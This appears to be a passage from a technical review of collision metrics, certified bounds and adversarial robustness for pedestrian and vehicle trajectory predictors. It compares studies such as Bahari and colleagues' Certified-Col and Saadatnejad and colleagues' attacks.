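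The same argument covers errors in the observed tracks, with M taken from a smoothing certificate. Suppose calibration on correct tracks gives a 95% radius of 2.6 m for a smoothed predictor. In a new scene, the robot computes a prediction from its measured track, and the farthest corner of the certified box is 1 m from that prediction. If the measured track is within R of the correct one, the prediction from the correct track lies in the box, so it is at most 1 m from the robot's prediction. The woman's true position is within 2.6 m of the prediction from the correct track with a probability of 95%. A circle of radius 3.6 m around the robot's prediction therefore contains her with a probability of at least 95%, whichever error within R an attacker chooses.

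The combination is unnecessary for ordinary sensor errors, because calibrating on measured tracks already accounts for them without the extra metre. It is useful mainly against attacks, or when the robot's sensors may become worse than they were during calibration.

Conformal prediction can also help choose the radius R. Geng and colleagues use it to bound the errors of a vehicle's perception system. They calibrate separately for different states of the vehicle because errors may be larger in some states, such as at high speed. The same approach, applied to whole tracks, would replace a designer's choice of R = 0.1 m with a radius that covers, say, 95% of measured tracks.

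### What an agent could do at most

A reachable set is calculated from limits on an agent's motion. Suppose the woman walks at 1.25 m/s and can accelerate by at most 2 m/s² in any direction. After t seconds, she is within ½ × 2 × t² = t² metres of the point she would have reached at constant velocity. If she can't run faster than 3 m/s, she is also within 3t metres of where she started.

| Time (s) | Farthest from the constant-velocity point (m) | Farthest from the start (m) | Range along her original direction (m) |
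|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 1.2 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 1.2 | 1.44 | 3.6 | 0.1 to 2.9 |
| 2.4 | 5.76 | 7.2 | −2.8 to 7.2 |
| 4.8 | 23.0 | 14.4 | −14.4 to 14.4 |

The set grows slowly at first, then quickly until the speed limit slows its growth. After 4.8 seconds it is a disc with a radius of 14.4 m, about thirteen times EqMotion's average final error. The disc includes some positions she can't quite reach, because she needs time to get up to 3 m/s. This approximation is safe because it only makes the set larger.

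*Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2025) describes the calculation for cars. It represents each car's position, heading, speed and rate of turn as ranges instead of single values. Other cars may use any acceleration and steering angle within preset limits. At each step, the ranges and the car's shape determine its occupancy, the area that some part of the car might cover. A plan passes if the self-driving car's occupancy doesn't overlap with another car's at any step.

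The calculation can account for errors in the observed state by starting from a range of positions and velocities. If the woman's position may be wrong by 0.1 m and her velocity by 0.25 m/s, her set grows by at most 0.1 + 0.25t metres, or 1.3 m after 4.8 seconds. The guarantee then covers both the observation error and her later choices, and it doesn't depend on a trained predictor.

Matthias Althoff and colleagues have worked on set-based prediction since at least 2010. Fan and colleagues describe methods from this research that check approximate reachable sets for collisions while the vehicle is driving. They also describe a 2020 study by Pek and colleagues, whose method replans the route in real time when the sets show a risk.

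Traffic rules can make the sets much smaller. With no other limits, a car travelling at 15 m/s that can accelerate, brake or swerve at up to 8 m/s² could have its centre anywhere in a disc of radius 36 m after three seconds, an area of about 4,100 m². If it also stays in its lane, doesn't reverse, and obeys a speed limit of 20 m/s, it would travel between 14 m, by braking hard to a stop, and 58 m, by accelerating to the limit. Its centre is therefore somewhere on 44 m of lane. If the car is 4.5 m long and the lane is 3.5 m wide, its occupancy is about 170 m².

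The smaller set is valid only if the other driver obeys the rules. A planner can drop a rule for a driver after detecting that the driver has broken it, but this doesn't help with the first violation.

### The cost of caution

Reachable sets allow for behaviour that almost never happens. Fan and colleagues say that the approximate versions often overestimate risk, make vehicles drive too cautiously, and can leave them with no permitted plan. The woman in the table could turn round and run, so after 4.8 seconds her set covers the whole pavement in both directions. A robot that had to avoid all of it could not go near her. Lindemann and colleagues call the same difficulty with large prediction regions the "robot freezing problem".

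Frequent replanning makes this less severe. If the robot can always stop in time, it doesn't have to avoid everywhere the woman could be in the next five seconds. Suppose it moves towards her at 1 m/s, plans every 0.4 seconds, and brakes at 2 m/s². It needs at most 0.9 seconds to stop, during which it travels at most 0.65 m and she can come at most 1.94 m closer. It can therefore continue until they are about 2.6 m apart, plus room for their bodies. She might still walk into it, but only after it had stopped. This approach works less well for a car, because stopping in a traffic lane can itself cause a collision.

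Another response is to replace the physical limits on a car's motion with ranges that it is likely to stay within. Muthali and colleagues use the predictor Trajectron++ to forecast each car's acceleration and rate of turn, and they calibrate a range around each forecast with an adaptive conformal method. A reachability calculation turns these ranges into areas on the road. These areas exclude motions that the vehicle model doesn't allow, but they contain the car only with a chosen probability.

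In their test on 100 nuScenes scenes, coverage was between 96.2% and 98.5% at all six prediction steps, against a target of 95%. The average area grew from 39 m² after half a second to 3,713 m² after three seconds, equal to a disc with a radius of 34 m. This is almost as large as the area in the example above for a car that ignores every traffic rule. Small uncertainties in acceleration and turning add up quickly, so using probabilities instead of physical limits helped mostly in the first second or so.

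That may still be enough for a planner that replans often. On 200 scenes from the Waymo driving dataset, a simulated car using these sets had no collisions, which is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 1.5%. With another conformal method, whose regions were much larger in the first second, the car had one collision, when a very large region forced it to swerve sharply. Avoiding collisions limited the car's progress. In the three seconds of planning, it covered on average only 54% of the distance to the point that the human driver had reached, compared with 31% under the other method. The other vehicles replayed their recorded movements, so they could not brake or give way in response to the simulated car.

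Fan and colleagues try to reduce caution by computing the sets more precisely. Precise calculations normally take too long to use on the road, so the researchers train a neural network to reproduce the results. The network is faster, but its results are not proven correct. If it leaves out part of a set, the planner may treat a dangerous position as safe. A guarantee would require a proven limit on the network's error, which is again a network verification problem.

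## How is a collision counted against a path and against a bound?

Studies of trajectory prediction often report a collision rate alongside the average error. The collision rate is the share of predictions in which two paths come closer than a set distance at the same moment. Bahari and colleagues extended this count from predicted paths to certified boxes. Both counts are calculated on recorded scenes that don't include the robot that would use the predictor.

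### Predicted neighbours and real neighbours

Kothari and colleagues defined two collision rates for TrajNet++, where each scene has one main pedestrian. Col-I is the percentage of scenes in which the main pedestrian's predicted path collides with a neighbour's predicted path. Col-II is the percentage in which the main pedestrian's predicted path collides with a neighbour's true path.

Suppose the woman and the man both kept left and passed safely, but the predictor forecasts that both keep right. The two predicted paths don't meet, so Col-I records no collision. But her predicted path runs along the side where the man actually walked, so Col-II records one. The figures below are for real scenes with interactions.

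| Predictor | Col-I (%) | Col-II (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter, which ignores neighbours | 16.2 | 22.1 |
| Social Force | 0.0 | 13.1 |
| ORCA | 0.0 | 15.0 |
| Network without neighbours | 13.6 | 14.8 |
| Same network with the velocity grid | 5.4 | 13.0 |

Social Force and ORCA are hand-written models that Kothari and colleagues tuned to avoid collisions, so their predicted people never collide with each other (Col-I). The predicted people still collide with the recorded neighbours (Col-II) in 13% to 15% of scenes, because they often pass others differently from how the real people did. The grid more than halved Col-I but lowered Col-II by less than two percentage points. Col-I therefore mostly measures whether the predicted paths are compatible with each other, while Col-II also depends on whether they match the recorded ones.

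A predictor can have a low Col-I and still make useless forecasts. For example, if it predicted that everyone would stay at their last observed positions, it would almost never produce a collision. Kothari and colleagues therefore want to reduce Col-I without increasing the distance errors.

### How close is a collision?

The TrajNet++ paper doesn't give the distance at which two paths collide. Alia, Chraibi and Seyfried (2025), in *Social LSTM with Dynamic Occupancy Modeling for Realistic Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction*, draw a circle of radius 0.2 m around each person and count a collision when two circles overlap, so the centres are less than 0.4 m apart. They credit this convention to TrajNet++. Weng, Hoshino and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Metrics Matter*, use a radius of 0.1 m, so the centres must be less than 0.2 m apart. The 0.4 m threshold covers four times the area of the 0.2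 m threshold, so the two studies' collision rates are not comparable.

The result also depends on whether the check covers the time between steps. The woman and the man get about a metre closer in each 0.4-second step. If they walk straight through each other, a check made only at the steps catches the collision 40% of the time with a limit of 0.2 m and 80% of the time with a limit of 0.4 m.

Weng and colleagues avoid this by comparing the straight segments that two people cover during the same step. Taken literally, their definition can count collisions that did not happen. If two people walk in single file, 0.6 m apart, and each covers 0.5 m per step, the follower's segment ends 0.1 m from where the leader's starts. That counts as a collision, although the two are never closer than 0.6 m. This may help explain why people in leader-follower pairs "collide" in 2.8% of cases in the recordings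 themselves, compared with 0.5% for all pedestrians, although followers may also walk closer to others.

### Collisions within a joint prediction

A joint predictor usually returns several versions of the whole scene. Suppose it returns two, and the woman's ADE is 0.2 m and the man's is 1.0 m in the first, while the errors are swapped in the second. The usual score is calculated from each person's best version, which gives 0.2 m, although neither version has an error that low for both people. Weng and colleagues average the ADE over the people in each version and then choose the best version, which gives 0.6 m.

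When each predictor returned 20 predictions, joint errors were about twice as large as separately scored ones. AgentFormer's FDE, for example, rose from 0.39 to 0.75 m. The difference was larger in a crowded scene. AgentFormer's ADE rose from 0.25 to 0.62 m in a scene with 25.7 people on average, but only from 0.45 to 0.48 m in one with 1.4. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because with 26 people who each have a few options, even a good predictor is unlikely to get everyone right in any one of 20 tries.

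The joint collision rate is the share of people whose predicted path comes within 0.2 m of somebody else's in the same version, averaged over the versions. Weng and colleagues retrained AgentFormer to reduce the joint error as well as the separate error, and its collision rate fell from 6.3% to 5.4%, although the training didn't penalise collisions. They made the same change to a second predictor, View Vertically, and its average collision rate rose, so lower joint error doesn't guarantee fewer collisions.

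Waymo's *Interaction Prediction* defines an overlap rate for a driving benchmark in which entrants forecast pairs of road users together. The rate uses the model's highest-confidence joint prediction. If either agent overlaps at any step with the other, or with any other object visible when the prediction began, the whole prediction counts as one overlap. The rate is the number of overlaps divided by the number of joint predictions. Waymo ranks entries by how well they match the recorded futures, not by overlap rate.

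These rates also divide by different totals. Suppose a joint prediction covers three people and two of them collide.

| Rate | What it is a share of | Result for this scene |
|---|---|---|
| Col-I | Scenes, judged by the main pedestrian | 100% or 0%, depending on who that is |
| Joint collision rate | People | 67% |
| Waymo overlap rate, extended to three agents | Joint predictions | 100% |

### Collision rates without collisions

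People in these recordings almost never bump into each other. When Weng and colleagues applied their 0.2 m limit to the true paths in ETH and UCY, they found a collision rate of 0.5% on average and 2.1% in the densest scene. These counted collisions are presumably people walking very close together, or small errors in the tracks. A predicted rate of 6.3% therefore means that the predictor put 6.3% of pedestrians implausibly close to somebody else, not that 6.3% would have had an accident.

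In a dense crowd, real people also come closer together than the collision threshold. Alia and colleagues used recordings from the 2022 Festival of Lights in Lyon, with 0.2 to 2.2 people per square metre. Many people were less than 0.4 m apart, so a fixed radius of 0.2 m produces false collisions. In one frame, the distances implied an average radius of 0.163 m. The researchers therefore fitted the radius to the recorded distances during training, but kept a threshold of 0.4 m between centres for the final evaluation. By that measure, an ordinary predictor's paths collided in 51% of cases in the densest scenes. Some of these collisions would also appear on the true paths, but the study doesn't report how many. Publishing the collision rate for the true paths next to the predicted rate, as Weng and colleagues do, would make such figures much easier to interpret.

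### Counting neighbours inside the box

Bahari and colleagues define Certified-Col as the percentage of scenes in which at least one neighbour lies inside the certified bound of the predicted path. Their ordinary collision rate, Col, uses the neighbours' true paths, like Col-II, and Certified-Col presumably does the same. This would keep the calculation simple, because an error in a pedestrian's observed track can change the predicted path but not where the neighbours actually walked. A certified version of Col-I, which uses the neighbours' predicted paths, would need a bound for each person. The paper doesn't specify the collision distance or whether the check covers all twelve steps or only the last.

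The definition leaves out some collisions. At step 6, the woman's box runs from 2.6 to 3.4 m forward and from 0.3 to 0.9 m sideways. If the man is at (3.0, 0.2), he is outside the box, so Certified-Col doesn't count him. But a perturbation might move her prediction to (3.0, 0.3), 0.1 m from him, which is a collision under either of the usual distances.

The problem is clearest when R is close to zero, because each box then shrinks almost to the predicted point and Certified-Col falls almost to zero, even if the predicted path runs within a few centimetres of the man. Certified-Col as defined is therefore not an upper limit on the collision rate, since it can be lower than the ordinary collision rate.

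The remedy is to enlarge the box by the collision distance d. A scene then counts if any neighbour is less than d from the box at any step, with the distance computed from the forward and sideways gaps, as between two agents' boxes. In the example, the forward gap is zero and the sideways gap is 0.1 m, so the scene counts at d = 0.2 m. When R is zero, the new rate equals Col-II checked at the steps. For larger R, if the boxes are correct and no neighbour comes within d of them, no perturbation within R can make the smoothed prediction collide at any of the twelve steps. The count with enlarged boxes is therefore an upper limit on the number of scenes with such a collision, even if an attacker chooses the worst perturbation separately for each scene.

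The box may be a loose bound. As the constant-velocity example showed, the positions a prediction can reach may form a disc that leaves out the corners of the box. A person standing near a corner then counts as a collision, even though no allowed perturbation moves the prediction there.

The twelve boxes also don't form a set of possible paths, because the perturbation that takes her prediction to the left edge at step 4 may not be the one that takes it to the right edge at step 9. This doesn't inflate a strict worst-case count, since one collision at one step is enough and the attacker needs only one perturbation to cause it. It does matter if someone reads the rate as a measure of everyday risk, because an ordinary sensor error produces a single path with one position in each box, while the count covers every position in all twelve. The check between steps is also looser, because it has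 to allow for a path from any point in one box to any point in the next.

### A crowd with no predictor in it

How often would a box contain somebody if people simply stood at random? With ρ people per square metre and a box of area A, the probability is

1 − e^(−ρA).

A square box with an FBD of 0.99 m, the average for smoothed EqMotion, is 1.4 m wide and covers 1.96 m². At 0.2 people per square metre, the lowest density in the Lyon recordings, it contains someone 32% of the time. With noise on all agents' tracks, FBD was 1.21 m, so the box covers 2.93 m² and contains someone 44% of the time at the same density. The table includes two other densities and, for comparison, the chance that someone is within 0.2 m of a single predicted position.

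| Region at one step | Area (m²) | 0.05 people per m² | 0.2 people per m² | 1 person per m² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 0.2 m of one position | 0.13 | 0.6% | 2.5% | 12% |
| Box, FBD 0.99 m | 1.96 | 9% | 32% | 86% |
| Box, FBD 1.21 m | 2.93 | 14% | 44% | 95% |
| Box, FBD 0.99 m, enlarged by 0.2 m | 3.21 | 15% | 47% | 96% |

These calculations used no predictor, yet they produce rates from 9% to 96% for the boxes. Bahari and colleagues report Certified-Col values around 50%, which box size and density alone could produce. The rate can still rank predictors on the same scenes, but a rate measured in a station at rush hour is of little use for estimating the rate on a quiet street. Checking all twelve steps would raise the percentages further, because a neighbour who is outside the last box may be inside an earlier one.

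The rate depends on the box's shape as well as its FBD. A box 1.9 m long and 0.55 m wide also has an FBD of 0.99 m, but it covers only 1.05 m² and contains somebody 19% of the time at the middle density.

Real pedestrians keep clear of strangers, which lowers the rate compared with random placement, but they also walk with friends, which raises it. Weng and colleagues found that 44% of the pedestrians in ETH and UCY moved in parallel with someone else. If the woman's companion walks 0.6 m to her side and the prediction is exactly right, he is inside a 1.4 m box at the last step, and Certified-Col records a collision even though the two are only walking together.

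One could measure this effect by moving the same boxes from the predicted paths to the true ones and counting collisions again. If the collision rate were 50% on the predicted paths and 40% on the true ones, prediction errors would account for ten percentage points, and the crowd and the box size for the other 40.

### Cars are not circles

A single limit on the distance between centres works tolerably for pedestrians but not for cars. Two cars, each 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, overlap if one is directly behind the other and their centres are less than 4.5 m apart. If the same cars are side by side in lanes 3.5 m wide, their centres are only 3.5 m apart but they do not touch. A limit of 4.5 m would therefore count every overtaking car as a crash, and a limit of 1.8 m would miss most rear-end collisions.

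A usable count therefore needs each car's footprint, a rectangle with the right length, width and heading. Two rectangles are apart if a straight line separates them, and it is enough to check the directions of their sides. For each direction, the test projects both rectangles onto a line in that direction and checks whether the projections overlap. If the projections are disjoint in any direction, the cars don't touch.

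Many predictors return only positions, so a collision check has to infer a car's heading from the direction of its predicted path. This works well when cars move fast. In slow traffic, where a car may move only 10 cm in a step, a sideways error of 10 cm turns the heading by 45 degrees. Even a 10-degree error increases how far the car extends to each side from 0.9 m to about 1.3 m.

Counting a collision only when the other agent's centre is inside the certified box misses far more possible overlaps for cars than for people. Suppose the certified box for one car's centre is 1.4 m square and both cars point in the same direction. They may overlap whenever the other car's centre is less than 4.5 m from the box lengthwise and less than 1.8 m from it sideways. That region is a rectangle of 10.4 by 5.0 m, or 52 m². The original definition covers only 1.96 m² of it, about 4%. If neither heading is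 known, the safe choice is to treat each car as a circle through its corners. The region then grows to about 103 m² and includes the next lane, so normal traffic would count as a collision. A useful certified overlap rate for vehicles therefore requires a bound on heading as well as position.

### Probability, time and severity

A yes-or-no count treats a distance of 0.19 m as a collision and 0.21 m as safe. It also gives the same weight to a collision that almost any sensor error would cause and one that requires a perfectly chosen perturbation. An estimated probability can distinguish between these two collisions.

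The share p of noisy smoothing runs that end in a collision is a misleading estimate of the collision probability, because the noise is much larger than real sensor errors. The smoothing theorem limits this share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + R/σ) under any perturbation within R, but that limit can be low even when the smoothed path ends in a collision. Suppose the man stands exactly where the smoothed path ends, the box is 1.4 m wide, and the noisy predictions follow a normal distribution. At R/σ = 0.5, they have a standard deviation of 1.4 m in each direction, so only about 1% of them end within 0.2 m of him, and the certified limit at that step is 3.4%. A meaningful probability would require a model of the actual sensors' errors and a model of how likely the woman is to pick each of her options. It would be only as good as those two models, while the enlarged box needs neither.

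Time to collision is the time left until two people come within the collision distance if both keep their current velocities. For the woman and the man, 2.5 m apart and closing at 2.5 m/s, it is 0.84 seconds with a collision distance of 0.4 m. For two companions walking side by side at the same velocity it is infinite, so the measure doesn't mistake them for people about to collide. Alia and colleagues compared their own training method with an earlier one that penalises short times to collision. On scenes of mixed density, the earlier method cut the collision rate from 39.3% to 26.1% but increased ADE from 25.7 to 28.8 cm. Their own method cut the collision rate to 29.9% and reduced ADE slightly, to 24.8 cm. The evaluation counted distances and not times, so its results couldn't reflect the earlier method's ability to tell companions from people about to collide.

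A certified box can also give the earliest time at which any perturbation within R could make the prediction collide, which is the first step at which the enlarged box reaches a neighbour. Certified-Col counts a possible collision at step 3, when a robot has 1.2 seconds to react, the same as one at step 12, when it has 4.8 seconds and will receive eleven new observations before then.

Alia and colleagues use a simple measure of severity as a training penalty, 1 − d/τ, where d is the predicted distance between two people and τ is the collision distance. With τ = 0.4 m, the penalty is 0.75 at a distance of 0.1 m and 0.25 at 0.3 m. It grades the overlap but ignores speed, so two friends brushing shoulders can receive a larger penalty than two people in a glancing head-on collision. Speed matters much more for vehicles. A car that hits something at 10 m/s has four times the kinetic energy it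 would have at 5 m/s, but Waymo's rate counts each collision as one overlap.

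## How far apart are certified and standard collision rates?

In what seems to be the only published comparison, Bahari and colleagues found certified collision rates five to six times as high as standard ones for four pedestrian predictors on TrajNet++. The standard rate (Col) counts scenes in which the predicted path hits a neighbour's true path, and the certified rate (Certified-Col) counts those with a neighbour inside the certified box. All rows use R = 0.1 m and 100 noisy copies, but the paper gives only a range for σ (0.08 to 0.4 m), not the value used for each row.

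| Predictor | FDE, base (m) | FDE, smoothed (m) | Certified-FDE (m) | Col, base (%) | Col, smoothed (%) | Certified-Col (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social-Force | 1.25 | 1.26 | 2.27 | 7.4 | 8.0 | 46 |
| D-Pool | 1.14 | 1.23 | 2.0 | 9.4 | 9.0 | 49 |
| AutoBot | 1.14 | 1.17 | 2.05 | 8.8 | 9.3 | 53 |
| EqMotion | 1.12 | 1.14 | 2.07 | 10.1 | 10.6 | 57 |

Smoothing changes the standard collision rate by at most 0.6 percentage points, and for D-Pool it lowers the rate. Almost all of the gap between the certified and standard rates therefore comes from counting neighbours in a box instead of near a path.

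Which model has the largest gap depends on whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio. Social-Force has the smallest difference of the four models, with Certified-Col 38 percentage points above Col, but the largest ratio, with Certified-Col 5.75 times Col. EqMotion has the largest difference (46 points) and the smallest ratio (5.4). Bahari and colleagues interpret Social-Force's gap as a sign that it is sensitive to input noise. Its boxes are the largest of the four, which supports that interpretation, but the difference in percentage points would make it the least sensitive.

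The factor of five to six is also specific to this benchmark. In a random crowd with 0.05 people per square metre, the collision rate for a 1.4 m box is about 15 times the rate for a single predicted position. At one person per square metre, where the box is seldom empty, the factor is seven.

### Do the rankings agree?

In this table, certification raises the smoothed predictors' collision rates but does not change their order. Social-Force has the lowest Col and Certified-Col, followed by D-Pool, AutoBot and EqMotion. The order by FDE is exactly the reverse, so EqMotion is the most accurate predictor but has the highest collision rate by either measure. Certification does change the order by accuracy, with D-Pool lowest on Certified-FDE and EqMotion third.

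The predictors rank slightly differently before and after smoothing. AutoBot has fewer collisions than D-Pool before smoothing but more afterwards. Someone choosing between the two by their standard collision rates before smoothing would therefore pick AutoBot, which has the higher Certified-Col.

Four predictors can't establish much, because two unrelated rankings of four items agree by chance once in 24 times. Without Social-Force, which differs from the others in using hand-written avoidance rules, three neural networks remain, and the chance of agreement rises to one in six. Some of the differences are also tiny. If D-Pool and AutoBot were tested on separate sets of scenes, each set would need about 74,000 scenes for the difference between 9.0% and 9.3% to reach two standard errors. Using the same scenes for both predictors lowers that number, but the table has no error margins. The difference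 between 49% and 53% would need only about 1,250 scenes per set.

Box size explains part of the order. The difference between Certified-FDE and FDE is a rough guide to it, and among the neural networks this difference rises together with Certified-Col:

- D-Pool: 0.77 m and 49%
- AutoBot: 0.88 m and 53%
- EqMotion: 0.93 m and 57%

Social-Force is an exception to the pattern, with a difference of 1.01 m and a Certified-Col of 46%. Its avoidance rules may keep its predicted paths, and therefore its boxes, farther from other people. The boxes may also be long and narrow, which would give them less area for the same diagonal.

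A different choice of σ could reverse the order, because D-Pool's row probably comes from a larger σ than EqMotion's, and a larger σ tends to give smaller boxes.

A rough calculation can assume that the boxes are square, people stand at random, and only the last step counts. EqMotion's box, with a final bound half-diameter (FBD) of 0.99 m, would then contain somebody 57% of the time at a density of 0.43 people per square metre. With enough noise to raise EqMotion's FDE to 1.2 m, its FBD falls to 0.78 m, and the figure would drop to 41%. EqMotion would then have a lower Certified-Col than any predictor in the table and still be more accurate than smoothed D-Pool. The other predictors could use more noise too, so this doesn't make EqMotion the best of the four. A fair comparison would plot Certified-Col against FDE across the whole range of σ, as Bahari and colleagues do for FBD.

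### Limits from below and from above

When an attack and a correct certificate cover the same predictor, scenes and perturbations, the true worst-case collision rate lies between the rate the attack causes and the certified upper bound. A small gap between them would show that the certificate is tight, but a large gap could come from either a loose certificate or a weak attack.

On a subset of TrajNet++, Bahari and colleagues' attack within R raised the base EqMotion's final error (FDE) from 1.12 to 1.73 m, while the smoothed EqMotion had a Certified-FDE of 1.87 m. The 14 cm gap doesn't show that the certificate is tight, because the two figures belong to different models. The base model's worst case is at least 1.73 m, with no proven upper limit. The smoothed model's worst case is at most 1.87 m if the box is correct. Its only lower limit is the model's error without an attack, which is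 1.14 m on the full test set, so the interval is about 0.7 m wide.

The comparison also doesn't show that smoothing reduced the worst case. That would require the smoothed model's certified error to be lower than the base model's error under attack, but it is higher.

TrajRS offers stronger evidence on this point. Zhang and colleagues attacked the original predictors with projected gradient descent and measured the share of scenes in which the predictions stayed close enough to the true path. A better attack could only lower this share, so it is an upper limit on how often the original predictors are safe. The certified safety rate is a lower limit for the smoothed predictors, and it stayed above the attacked rate until the radius approached the ceiling set by σ and the number of noisy copies. Smoothing therefore improved robustness in these tests, but the tests did not measure collisions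 and required only that the best of 20 predictions have an average error within 2 m.

### Predicted collisions under attack

Before they turned to certification, Saadatnejad, Bahari and colleagues looked for small changes to one pedestrian's observed track that make a predictor forecast a collision (*Are socially-aware trajectory prediction models really socially-aware?*, 2021). They moved each observed position by at most 0.2 m and left the neighbours' tracks unchanged. They counted a collision when the pedestrian's predicted path came within 0.2 m of a neighbour's at the same time step.

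It is hard to choose which neighbour the attack should make the pedestrian hit, and at which time step. The first version pulls the pedestrian towards all neighbours at all steps, which wastes effort on people who are far away. It produced collisions in 44.7% of cases against D-Pool. The second version aims at the closest neighbour and step and raised the rate to 84.8%, but the easiest collision may be with another neighbour or at another step. The final version gives every combination of neighbour and step a weight and adjusts the weights together with the perturbation until almost all the weight is on one combination. It reached 88.0%.

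The table gives the final version's results for six neural networks, which differ mainly in how they use information about neighbours. The last two used other datasets or data preparation, so only the first four are directly comparable.

| Predictor | Predicted collisions, clean (%) | Under attack (%) | Average change per position (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social-LSTM | 7.8 | 89.8 | 0.031 |
| Social-Attention | 9.4 | 86.4 | 0.057 |
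| Social-GAN | 13.9 | 85.0 | 0.034 |
| D-Pool | 7.3 | 88.0 | 0.042 |
| Social-STGCNN | 16.3 | 59.1 | 0.11 |
| PECNet | 15.0 | 64.9 | 0.071 |

These perturbations can be much larger than the ones that Bahari and colleagues later certified. Moving nine positions by 0.2 m each gives a Euclidean norm of 0.6 m, six times R. A second experiment with D-Pool comes closer. Saadatnejad and colleagues lowered the limit to 0.03 m per position, and the attack still raised predicted collisions from 7.3% to 37.3%. Nine changes of 0.03 m have a norm of 0.09 m, just inside the certified radius. (The published algorithm applies the limit to each coordinate instead of each position, which would allow a norm of up to 0.127 m.)

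Training D-Pool further on attacked examples cut its collision rate under attack from 37.3% to 14.7%, but raised FDE from 1.23 to 1.28 m. Training on randomly perturbed examples lowered the collision rate only to 36.1%. The 14.7% figure comes from one attack, so the worst case may be higher.

A test with a smoothing filter shows how misleading such a figure can be. Fitting a polynomial to each observed track before prediction reduced the collision rate under the 0.2 m attack from 88.0% to 61.6%, but the rate rose to 72.0% when the attack was designed to account for the filter. An attack on a smoothed predictor would likewise have to account for the noise, the denoiser and the median, because a perturbation designed for the base predictor would probably underestimate the worst case.

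Saadatnejad and colleagues also tested perturbations found for one predictor on others. Among the four neural networks trained on TrajNet++ data, these transferred perturbations caused collisions in 41% to 88% of cases. For Social-Force, the rate never exceeded 1.3%. This is only a weak lower limit, since the perturbations were designed for other predictors, but it is far below Social-Force's Certified-Col of 46%. Social-Force moves all its predicted people out of each other's way, while Certified-Col compares its boxes with the neighbours' actual paths.

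A more recent result for vehicles is very different. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* tests Trajectron++ on simulated left turns in front of an oncoming car. On clean tracks, 1.5% of the predicted paths collided with the oncoming car's recorded path, and no attack raised this above 2.1%, even those that required physically impossible driving. The paper attributes this partly to the scenario, because a turning car can avoid the oncoming one by turning more widely, so a large prediction error often leads away from a collision. The count is also stricter than the one for pedestrians, because it averages over 100 predicted paths per scene and involves only one other vehicle.

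The same paper describes a more dangerous attack, in which the turning driver hits the oncoming car while the prediction continues to show a safe turn. The attack alters the driver's future path as well as the observed one. When it was restricted to drivable motions, 72% of the altered paths ended in a collision, but only 1.8% of the predicted paths did. The attack moved the observed positions by only 2 to 3 cm on average. The collision rate is high partly because the tests let the driver choose any drivable future path. Col and Certified-Col don't capture this danger if they use the originally recorded futures. Because the prediction barely changes, a small certified box could be correct while the real car drives somewhere else.

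### How much of the gap could be real?

D-Pool's attacked rate of 37.3% and its Certified-Col of 49% are not directly comparable, so they don't show that three quarters of the certified rate reflects collisions an attack can cause. The attacked rate is for the base predictor, while Certified-Col is for the smoothed one. The attack moves two predicted paths together, while Certified-Col uses the neighbours' true paths. The two studies also report different clean FDEs for D-Pool, 1.23 m and 1.14 m, so they must have used different trained models or test scenes.

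Measuring collisions against the neighbours' recorded paths, as Col does, could make an attack easier because those paths can't change. In one example, Saadatnejad and colleagues designed a perturbation as if the neighbours' predicted paths would also stay fixed. It failed because the predictor moved those paths out of the way.

No published study seems to have both attacked and certified the same smoothed predictor on collisions. Bahari and colleagues certified collisions, but they attacked the smoothed predictor only in example scenes, to see whether its predictions left the boxes. Zhang and colleagues attacked the original predictors and certified the smoothed ones, but measured distance errors. Schumann and colleagues attacked smoothed vehicle predictors, but also measured only distance errors and computed no certificates.

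The missing experiment would search the ball of radius R in every scene for a perturbation that brings the smoothed path within the collision distance of a neighbour's true path. The share of scenes where this attack succeeds is a lower bound on the worst-case collision rate. The upper bound is Certified-Col with each box enlarged by the collision distance. The attack and the certificate would have to use the same σ and the same scenes.

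Until somebody runs it, the random crowd roughly indicates how much looseness to expect. The table assumes 0.43 people per square metre, the density at which EqMotion's box contains somebody 57% of the time. The disc is the area a linear predictor could reach if its two coordinates were equally sensitive and responded to unrelated errors, as in the constant-velocity example.

| Region at the last step | Area (m²) | Chance that it contains somebody |
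|---|---|---|
| Within 0.2 m of the smoothed prediction | 0.13 | 5% |
| Disc of reachable predictions | 1.54 | 48% |
| Certified box | 1.96 | 57% |
| Disc enlarged by 0.2 m | 2.54 | 67% |
| Box enlarged by 0.2 m | 3.21 | 75% |

For such a predictor, the corners of the box add nine percentage points that no perturbation can produce, but leaving out the collision distance lowers the count by more than that. The true worst-case rate is 67%, compared with 57% for the published kind of count and 75% for the safe one. A neural network may not be able to reach as much of its box, which would make its true rate lower. Even so, a large gap doesn't by itself prove that the bound is loose.

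Even a worst-case collision rate of 67% would be little help in estimating the rate under ordinary sensor errors. In a random crowd, an error that is independent of the neighbours' positions leaves the collision rate at 5%, because the shifted prediction is as likely to have somebody near it as the original one. The entire rise from 5% to 67% comes from choosing the most damaging perturbation for each scene. Random errors also move the prediction less. With a norm of 0.1 m spread over the 18 coordinates of a track, a random error typically moves the linear predictor's final position by about 0.23 m, compared with 0.7 m for the most damaging error of the same size.

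Real predictors have learned to keep people apart, so random errors cause some extra collisions. When Saadatnejad and colleagues added random noise averaging 0.2 m per position, D-Pool's predicted collisions rose from 7.3% to 17.6%. They cite studies in which cameras misjudged people's positions by more than 0.2 m on average, so this much noise is realistic. This noise is about six times the certified radius, yet it caused fewer than half as many collisions as the attack limited to 0.03 m per position. Certified-Col is therefore a poor estimate of how often a predictor would forecast collisions in everyday use.

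### Collisions of a robot in a crowd

All these rates count predicted paths that come too close to somebody. Only one experiment by Bahari and colleagues, the crowd-crossing test of the denoiser, counts collisions of a robot that acts on its predictions. The reward in this test scores how well the robot completes the crossing.

| Robot | Noise in the input | Collisions (%) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
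| Without denoiser | 0 | 13.1 | 0.272 |
| Without denoiser | 0.2 | 21.0 | 0.230 |
| With denoiser | 0.2 | 15.1 | 0.263 |

The noise added 7.9 percentage points to the collision rate, and the denoiser removed 5.9 of them, about three quarters. The reward recovered by a similar proportion. There is no result for the denoiser with clean input, so the test doesn't show whether it does harm when the sensors work well.

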